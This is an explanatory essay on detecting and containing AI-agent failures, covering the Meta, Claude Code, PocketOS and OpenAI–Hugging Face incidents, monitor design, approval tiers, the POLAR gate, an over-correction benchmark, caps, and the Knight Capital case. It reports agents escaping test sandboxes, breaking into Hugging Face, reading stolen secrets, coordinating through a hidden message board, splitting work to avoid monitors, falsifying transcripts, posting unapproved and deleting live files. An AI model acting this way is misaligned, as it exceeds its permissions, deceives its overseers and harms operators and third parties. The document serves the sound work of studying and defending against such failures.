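He could not recover the files from his local Git folder because the script had also deleted the file contents and history stored there. The surviving index listed 7,221 file paths but not their contents. As with the PocketOS backups, the copies were stored where the same deletion could reach them. Claude Code's undo feature doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands, as the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes from the product's documentation.

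The agent's script was faulty and broke the instruction to leave the originals alone. The developer's setup allowed the script to delete live files, and Reddit users criticised him for not keeping a remote copy. Some suggested file-recovery software or Windows shadow copies. TechRadar doesn't report whether he tried either, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was permanent.

### Meta: a forum post and two hours of exposure

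At Meta in March 2026, an agent contributed to a data exposure without changing any access settings itself. Jyoti Mann first reported the incident for The Information in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, based on internal communications and an incident report. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

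Another employee followed the advice, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which draws on Mann's report. Employees without authorisation could then access systems containing sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, or over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

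A reviewer who spotted the bad advice in the post before the employee acted on it could have prevented the entire exposure. The reports don't give the time between the post and the employee's action, so we can't tell whether a 30-minute review would have been fast enough. Once the exposure had begun, a review that finished 30 minutes later could have shortened it by about 90 minutes, if someone could restore the access controls at once.

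Shortening the exposure by three quarters wouldn't necessarily prevent three quarters of the harm. One person could copy a sensitive file in the first minute, or nobody might look at anything for two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". That statement is the only basis for the claim that no misuse occurred.

Meta also put much of the responsibility on the employee. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a spokesperson who said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by making other checks. A footer identified the post as a bot's. Meta's account is fair about who changed the access, but posting the answer was also an action, which the agent took without approval, and the advice was wrong.

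Narrower credentials for the agent would have prevented this only if they had also stopped it from posting. In ITPro's report, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Meta's systems let one employee, acting on a forum answer, open sensitive data to colleagues who had no right to it. The reports don't explain which control should have stopped that, or how much of the two hours passed before anyone noticed the problem and how much went into fixing it.

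### How many people it would take to read everything

An organisation could try to shorten the delays by having people read every action as it happens. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to read one action. (All these numbers are invented.) The number of reviewers needed is

1,000 × 60 × 30 / 3,600 = 500.

The organisation would need one reviewer for every two agents, or 500 reading without a pause at any given moment. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40, it would need 2,100 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or breaks.

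A reviewer may need less than thirty seconds for a simple file read and far more for an action that makes sense only alongside twenty earlier ones. If the average rose to two minutes, the organisation would need 2,000 people reading at once, twice the number of agents.

If a team has slightly too few reviewers, the delay grows throughout the day. With 400 reviewers instead of 500, the team reads 48,000 actions an hour while the agents take 60,000, so after eight hours the backlog is 96,000 actions. If the team reads them in order, the latest action waits two hours for review. Even with no backlog, a reviewer who opened the PocketOS entry immediately and spent 30 seconds on it would have finished 21 seconds after the deletion.

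### What a 1% sample would find

The organisation could instead read a random 1% of actions. That is 600 an hour, enough work for five people. But if an agent takes one harmful action, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

The chance improves when the agent repeats the behaviour. If the organisation samples each action independently with probability p, the chance of picking at least one of k harmful actions is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a 1% sample:

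| Harmful actions in the log | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring problem, such as an agent that regularly uses credentials from unrelated files, provided that the reviewers recognise it. It is poorly suited to catching a single catastrophic call. To have a 95% chance of including that call in the sample, the organisation would have to read 95% of all actions, which brings the number of reviewers back up to 475.

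## Monitoring that reads the log afterwards

A model can read logs much faster than a team of 475 people, so an organisation can have a model read nearly everything and pass only the suspicious cases to staff. In March 2026, OpenAI described such a system for the coding agents its employees use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, calls these agents a particularly sensitive test case because they can get into some company systems, inspect the code behind the safeguards and in some cases try to change it.

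### From a finished session to an alert

The March system works like this.

1. An employee's session with the agent ends. By then every action in it has already run.
2. The monitor, which is another model (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking), receives the full conversation. That includes the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
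3. The monitor looks for behaviour that doesn't fit what the user wanted, or that breaks internal security and compliance rules.
4. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it gives the case a category and a severity level.
5. The system alerts staff to suspicious cases, and they investigate. It doesn't show them the other conversations, partly for privacy.

The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, which a small team can read in full. Many came from OpenAI staff provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

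Seven alerts a day is a good result only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that nobody had. But employees tend to report what they notice, and a monitor is likely to catch the same conspicuous cases. If both missed a session, this comparison would not reveal it. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

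Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, went unmonitored. That could still be thousands of sessions in every ten million, and a custom setup may lack other standard safeguards.

### When the clock starts

The 30 minutes run from the end of the session, so the alert for an action early in a long session can come much later than 30 minutes after the action. If an agent deletes a volume five minutes into a six-hour session and the monitor takes the full 30 minutes, the alert comes 6 hours and 25 minutes after the deletion. If the deletion happened in the last minute, the alert would come about half an hour later.

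OpenAI acknowledged in March that a faster monitor would be more useful and could eventually judge actions before they run. By October, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitor was checking internal coding traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarised its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Review of the deletion in the example would then start within 30 minutes, however long the session lasted. Until that change is made, an action early in a long turn can still wait longer for review, because one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

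The October system also has more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before a person responds:

- **Activation probes.** These small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of what they pass goes on to the next layer anyway, in case they missed something. Internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.
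- **A reviewer model.** It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **An investigative agent.** It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to work out what happened.
- **An automated investigation.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person. This could expose a log that is wrong, like the one in Joshi's test that recorded a completed command as aborted.

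Monitoring coverage has grown as well. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

The reviewer model relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may become less informative. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training can give a model more control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well a reviewer model would do. The reviewer would still have the tool calls and their results, but these often show what an agent did but not its aim.

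### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they left their test environment.

Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wasn't running the monitors for misaligned behaviour on these evaluations, so they could not have helped. OpenAI's ordinary security tools did raise alerts. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

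| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Responders find that agents have administrator access to the service, take it offline and block the known routes |
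| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders start stopping the runs at 17:37 |
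| 20 July | OpenAI's responders find credentials that match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. But the June alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and OpenAI did not detect its own part in the intrusion until a week after it ended.

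### Warnings that people read

No reviewer could have read about the PocketOS deletion in time to stop it. In the case of the 27 June alert, a tool detected the behaviour, and people read the alert and correctly identified the source. They had finished the detection, triage and reading steps of the delay formula with two weeks to spare, but nobody stopped the agents. A faster monitor would have shortened only the delays from those three steps, which weren't causing the problem.

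OpenAI doesn't explain why staff advised against stopping the run. One plausible reason is that an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do things that look like hacking, so staff may have thought the activity was explained once it was traced to ExploitGym. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise the significance of the agents' message board at the time, although an internal team had seen the board in May.

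OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which Metz and Stone also quote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Sabin (2026) says more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from later runs and got out through a different flaw. OpenAI acted much more firmly on 5 July and repaired the flaws that the investigation had found, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They still had the same reasons to look for a way out. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the evaluations paused until someone understood why agents kept trying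 to get out.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper says it saw the messages.

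On 19 July, by contrast, a faster response would have helped. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, agents in OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security tools.

### Deadlines and a new default

In its plan of action, OpenAI extends monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

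Under the new rule, an unresolved alert is itself a reason to stop a run, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had made a case for stopping it. If OpenAI had put the 19 July alert in its most severe category, a page sent as soon as the alert fired would have led to a pause by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes allowed for it. Either pause would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

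It's less clear that the rule would have changed the decision in June, because staff had an explanation for the alert and might have counted it as a false positive. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders found evidence of both in June, so such a list would have left less to their judgment.

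The pause still depends on people. In August OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it paged didn't respond, and on tools for halting all runs of a given type at once. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, up to an hour can pass between the monitor's finding and the pause. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over several days, but much too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

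OpenAI tested its expanded monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. As Diario TI notes, nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this replay. It is also unclear which escape the 30 minutes are counted from. The August report dates the agents' first outside connection after the restart to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server. An alert half an hour after that connection would have come about three days before the breach, so the replay may start from a later event. If it does, the result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first connection.

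A real case followed in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. Staff couldn't take back whatever the model had already sent, but they could investigate while the run was still going.

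### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI removes some of its product safeguards when it tests what a model can do. In the August report, it makes three claims about what these safeguards would have done in July.

The filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests from customers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks require hacking, so the filters would also have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI had asked. Turning the filters on would have prevented the intrusion mainly because it would have stopped the evaluation.

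The other two claims are more relevant to agents that leave their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's harness and standard instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task to less than 1% of what it was under the simpler instructions used in research. OpenAI also tested Codex's "auto-review" model, which examines certain tool calls before they run, on recordings of the incident. OpenAI found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

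We cannot tell from a recording what the agents would have done if an action had been blocked. These agents rarely gave up on a task, so some would probably have tried another route. But an agent would have needed many flagged actions in a row to get as far as it did, so blocking even one necessary step might have stopped it.

### What late review is still good for

Most of what is publicly known about the July agents comes from people reading logs afterwards. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of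 assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with that agent.

A reviewer looking at a single tool call, or even a whole session, would have had little chance of discovering an organisation of this size. Someone has to compare many sessions to see the pattern.

METR's team had around 1,300 very long transcripts to review and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its data also left out a small fraction of the activity. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but anyone who relies on an agent's log needs a copy that the agent can't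 alter.

Late review can also show why agents misbehave and what to fix. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat, so removing such tasks is a simple fix, but nobody would have found it by judging actions one at a time. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that, during one run, the model increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch and sometimes received a reward for succeeding.

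The March monitor led to a smaller fix. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried several ways around the restriction and split up what it was building so that no single step looked suspicious, before eventually switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

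Logs also help to assign responsibility if they cover people as well as agents. The July transcripts show which agent took which credential, but they can't show who decided that the June run could continue or that the evaluations could resume on 7 July. OpenAI compiled its own timeline, which covers those decisions without naming anyone. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so the independent evidence is about the agents' conduct and not the staff's. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. A later investigator could then at least compare what happened with what each person had the authority to do.

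Recorded failures also provide test cases for earlier checks. When a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI turned the incidents into evaluations, and it reports that models that improved on these also behaved more safely in real use. It also replayed such cases to test a monitor that can pause a running session. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists kinds of failure that the company's tests now cover, including destructive actions, attacks on systems outside the task and unauthorised requests from other agents. During training, OpenAI tracks how often monitors flag a model and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue.

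These tests can include only failures that someone has already found. They also become less realistic with age, because more capable models are better at noticing that a situation is artificial and may then behave differently. OpenAI therefore also audits current traffic and has people and models try to defeat its monitors, which can reveal failures not seen in earlier incidents.

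## Rules for which actions must wait, and limits on the rest

An operator has to hold some actions until a check has finished, because reading the log faster can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Holding every action would cause needless delay, since most tool calls are harmless. The operator therefore needs a way to choose which actions wait and a way to limit the damage from the rest.

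### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action runs unchecked. Without a check, the expected loss is pL.

A check costs c each time, in staff time, computing and delay. It misses a share m of the wrong actions, which leaves an expected loss of pmL. It also blocks a share f of the correct actions, and each false block costs B. The expected total with a check is c + pmL + (1 − p)fB. This is lower than pL, and the action should wait, when

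p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)fB.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average, and the right side is what the check costs.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the storage agent's deletions is wrong (p = 0.001) and that a reviewer misses one wrong deletion in five (m = 0.2). A review takes $2 of staff time. The reviewer also blocks 5% of the correct deletions, at $20 each, so the right side comes to about $3. (All these numbers are invented.)

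| Backup of the volume | Loss L | Benefit of the check | Cost of the check | Hold the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $400 | $3 | Yes |
| Tested, so a mistake costs only the restore | $2,000 | $1.60 | $3 | No |
| Untested, with a 10% chance that it fails | $51,800 | $41.44 | $3 | Yes |

The break-even loss is about $3,750. With no backup, the check would be worth running even if only one deletion in 133,000 were wrong, so the operator can decide without an accurate estimate of p. With a tested backup, small costs can change the decision. An automated check that cost one cent and had the same error rates would be worth running, since its total cost would be about $1.01, but it would not be if it blocked 10% of correct deletions instead of 5%.

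L is the loss that remains after any later review and repair. A deletion that staff can reverse for a week has a low L only if someone is likely to notice the mistake within the week.

The formula uses averages, so a company that a $500,000 loss would bankrupt should hold more actions for review than the formula indicates. It also applies to each action separately. A thousand deletions might each fall below the threshold but together destroy the business, which is one reason to limit the total as well.

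### Sorting actions into tiers

Nobody is going to estimate six quantities for every tool call. Published guidance sorts actions into a few categories instead.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, uses three factors in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*: the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Each factor has two levels. Stakes and reversibility together approximate L. Affordances relate more to p, because an agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions has more ways to go wrong unnoticed.

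The factors indicate how much real-time failure detection an agent needs, but they don't directly determine whether to hold a particular call. In the examples, deleting or overwriting data also counts as irreversible even if a backup exists. An operator who held every action classed as irreversible would therefore hold all three deletions in the table above.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published two different schemes for approval tiers. Under *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval. The stricter *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets only read-only operations run on their own. Low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and external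 messages need a stricter form of approval. The storage agent could rename a volume without approval under the first scheme but would have to wait for a reviewer under the second.

The stricter scheme could produce a lot of prompts, and AWS warns that reviewing everything leads people to approve without looking. It offers standing approvals as a partial remedy. A reviewer approves a narrow pattern once, such as deleting files in one temporary folder, and later calls that match it run without a prompt. AWS advises against standing approvals for a whole type of operation, because they remove human oversight from all operations of that type.

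According to AWS, ordinary deterministic code should assign the tier. If a language model did this after reading the same untrusted material as the agent, text in that material could cause the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. A model can still give advice that the code then checks. The code can also use timing and recent activity, so an agent's fortieth deletion at three in the morning could go into a higher tier than its first at noon.

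### When waiting does the harm

Holding an action for review can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a security agent sees customer data leaving a server and proposes to disconnect it. If the harness holds the call for ten minutes, the intruder has ten more minutes to copy data, which nobody can take back.

The cost rule can handle this case if the operator counts the harm from delaying a correct action. This adds (1 − p)tw to the right side, where t is the wait in minutes and w is the harm per minute. Suppose the agent is wrong one time in ten, a mistaken disconnection costs $20,000 in lost sales, and the leak costs $5,000 a minute. With the same miss rate as before, a ten-minute review saves $1,600 on average but costs $45,000 in delay, so the agent should disconnect the server at once.

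Wiping the server would also stop the leak, but it would destroy evidence and perhaps data. Taking the server off the network stops the leak, so the wipe can wait for a person's approval. An operator can therefore approve reversible responses to an intrusion in advance and still require case-by-case approval for destructive ones.

The same reasoning applies when a reviewer doesn't respond. AWS recommends timeouts that pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, and in its stricter guidance the default is typically to block. For the security agent, blocking the disconnection could be more dangerous than allowing it, so the operator has to decide beforehand which outcome is safe for each action.

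An emergency exemption also creates a weakness, because anyone who can convince the agent that there is an emergency can use it. The exemption should cover only a short list of named, reversible actions, however urgent the request sounds.

### POLAR: looking for an undo before acting

Tiers depend on someone judging whether an action can be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) described a gate that checks for a specific way to undo a call before allowing it to run.

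POLAR relies on a hand-written catalogue of what undoes each tool's action and on a snapshot of the current state, which it rebuilds every turn from the database and the calls the agent has actually made. When the agent proposes one or more changes, POLAR does the following.

1. It goes through the proposed calls from last to first and looks for an undo for each in the catalogue.
2. It checks any conditions against the snapshot. An undo might work only while a booking is still open, for example.
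3. It joins the undo steps into an inverse sequence, or reports the first step that has none.
4. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores.
5. It blocks the proposal if there is no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80, and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

An exact undo scores w, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry. A conditional undo scores w if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something such as a cancellation fee. An action that permanently uses something up or affects the outside world scores 0. With w = 0.9, a compensating action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and just passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks it. POLAR uses the lowest score, so ten harmless edits can't make up for one email to a customer.

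POLAR doesn't test the inverse sequence, and the version that Kang and colleagues tested doesn't simulate the state after the action. If the catalogue omits that a tool also notifies customers, POLAR could approve a call that nobody can fully undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks in three industries, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table shows the change in average task reward (scored from 0 to 1) compared with the same model without a gate.

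| Industry | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It fell most in retail, where gpt-oss-120b's reward dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods because a return affects the outside world. But customers are entitled to request returns. A requested return is hard to undo, but it is seldom a mistake, and refusing it fails the customer. In terms of the cost rule, POLAR estimates part of L and ignores p and B.

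The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues cut the catalogue until POLAR refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue. A plausible explanation is that weaker models often change bookings wrongly, so almost any refusal helps them, while refusals would block more correct changes by stronger models.

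Kang and colleagues point out that task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so POLAR's miss rate and false-block rate are unknown. POLAR can ask the user for confirmation instead of refusing, which might suit retail better, but Kang and colleagues withheld the results for that version because their records conflicted.

For each refusal, POLAR reports which step has no acceptable undo. A person deciding whether to approve the call could use that information even if the automatic block is too blunt.

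### Agents that undo correct work

Reversing an earlier action can itself cause harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a fault.

The benchmark has 365 tasks in six areas, including software, file management and banking. Each scored run starts with work known to be correct and a record in the workspace of why it was done that way. A message, a file or the agent's own notes then suggests that the work caused a problem, without naming a remedy. The evidence that would disprove this is somewhere the agent can't look, such as a provider's dashboard. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

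In one task, an infrastructure lead blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate's setting even though it had recognised that no replacement existed and that the removal would take the site off encrypted connections. Mao and colleagues measure harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on the state the agent leaves behind. In this task the events are 60 encrypted connections, which all succeed if the setting is intact and all fail if it is gone.

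Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code for over-correction, which means damaging work that was already correct. The share of runs with over-correction ranged from 12.50% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. They then tried three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses.

| Intervention | How it works | Runs with over-correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.89% |
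| Evidence rule | An instruction tells the agent not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that it can check in the workspace | 13.15% |
| Irreversible-action gate | The harness withholds those calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time | 11.91% |
| Live-signal gate | The same gate, switched on only when the recent transcript suggests that the agent has accepted false blame or is ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

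The irreversible-action gate cut over-correction by about 72%. The written instruction did almost as well, and the gap of about one percentage point could be chance. But they seem to work differently. Agents accepted the blame in 23% of runs with the gate and 17% with the instruction, so the gate was stopping some agents that had already been persuaded they were at fault.

Every accusation in the experiment is false, which makes the gate look better than it might in practice. A gate that refused all deletions and reversals would have scored perfectly. In real use some accusations are justified, and the same gate would delay or block the repairs. The experiment therefore gives no false-block rate to put in the cost rule, and Mao and colleagues suggest testing justified accusations in future work.

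It does show how much p can depend on the situation. Suppose one complaint in ten is false, and an agent undoes its work after every justified complaint and 42% of the false ones. About 4.4% of its reversals would then be wrong, compared with the 0.1% assumed earlier for deletions. Even with a tested backup and a loss of only $2,000, the benefit of a check would rise from $1.60 to about $71. An operator could reasonably let an agent edit files freely but hold any call that reverses verified work just after a complaint.

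The experiment also supports keeping emergency exemptions narrow. On a 100-point scale, average harm was 32.4 when the message stressed urgency, 35.8 when it invoked authority and 10.7 when it was neutral. The tasks in these groups differed in other ways too, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

### Limits that need no reader

Other controls restrict what an agent can reach and how much it can do before something stops it, without assessing each action. They work at any hour and don't require anyone to read a log.

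**Narrow credentials** make some mistakes impossible. The storage agent's credential could let it list volumes and mark them for deletion but not delete them. A separate program could then delete any volume that has been marked for seven days. The agent could still mark `old-exports` by mistake, but the company would have a week to notice. This fails if the agent finds a stronger credential elsewhere, as the agent at PocketOS did.

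**Caps** limit the rate or total number of an agent's actions. In the earlier formula H = min(L, h × delay), a cap on the rate reduces h and a cap on the total reduces L. Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to respond. An agent that deletes 2,000 records a minute empties a table of 3,000 in 90 seconds. If the database allows only 20 deletions a minute, the agent deletes 600 records before the engineer responds. If the database allows 100 deletions a day, the agent deletes at most 100 records that day, however long the engineer takes.

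The operator has to set a limit that counts the possible harm, such as the number of files deleted. In the Claude Code incident, one script deleted 48,218 live files, so a cap on tool calls would not have helped. The task required the agent to delete 7,332 files. If the operating system had stopped the script after 8,000 deletions, the developer would have lost at most 8,000 live files.

**Automatic cut-offs** stop the agent or withdraw its credentials until a person restarts it, whereas a cap only blocks the next deletion. This is useful because a blocked agent may look for a way around the block, like the OpenAI agent that responded to "Access is denied" by splitting up its work.

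Caps and cut-offs are of little use against a single catastrophic call. PocketOS lost its database to one request, which almost any limit on the number of deletions would have allowed. Operators therefore need pre-execution checks or narrow credentials for large single actions, and caps for small actions that add up.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a cut-off

The stockbroker Knight Capital showed what can happen without these limits long before anyone used AI agents. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

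In July 2012, Knight was installing new code on its order router, the system that sends orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the missed server the switch still turned that function on. The function was meant to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and hadn't retested the function.

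When the market opened on 1 August, the router began to process 212 customer orders and kept sending new ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute that the fault lasted. (A press release from the SEC (2013) refers to 4 million orders, but the legal order counts 4 million executed trades and puts the number of orders in the millions.)

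Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error with the old function. According to the SEC, Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

Senior staff did notice the positions at the opening. Knight's main risk monitor showed trades only after they had happened, couldn't stop new orders and didn't display the limits staff were supposed to watch for. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in under a second.

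The orders continued while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Like the wipe in the intrusion example, the repair could have waited if someone had first disconnected the router. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build a cut-off.

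### What brokers must check before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) contains the rule as adopted. It covers brokers with direct access to a trading venue and requires controls that act before an order enters the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a set of staff answers, explains the main requirements:

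- The broker must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for its own trading as a whole.
- It must reject orders with an abnormal price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- The checks must be automated if any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade. Manual checks are enough only for an entirely manual trade.
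- The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own.
- Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade, so post-hoc review continues alongside the earlier checks.

Most of this would also apply to AI agents. An operator that runs many agents needs a combined cap that the agents cannot change, since a thousand agents could each stay within a modest limit and still do enormous damage together. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, a check that could have exposed the fault almost immediately. An equivalent check for the Claude Code script would have compared the number of files it was deleting with the 7,332 it was supposed to delete.

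Brokers can measure their exposure more easily than operators of AI agents can, because every order has a price and a quantity, so the total can be added up in dollars. Deleted files, sent messages and changed permissions have no common unit, so an operator would need a separate limit for each. Stopping an agent can also be messier, because it may leave a database migration half finished.

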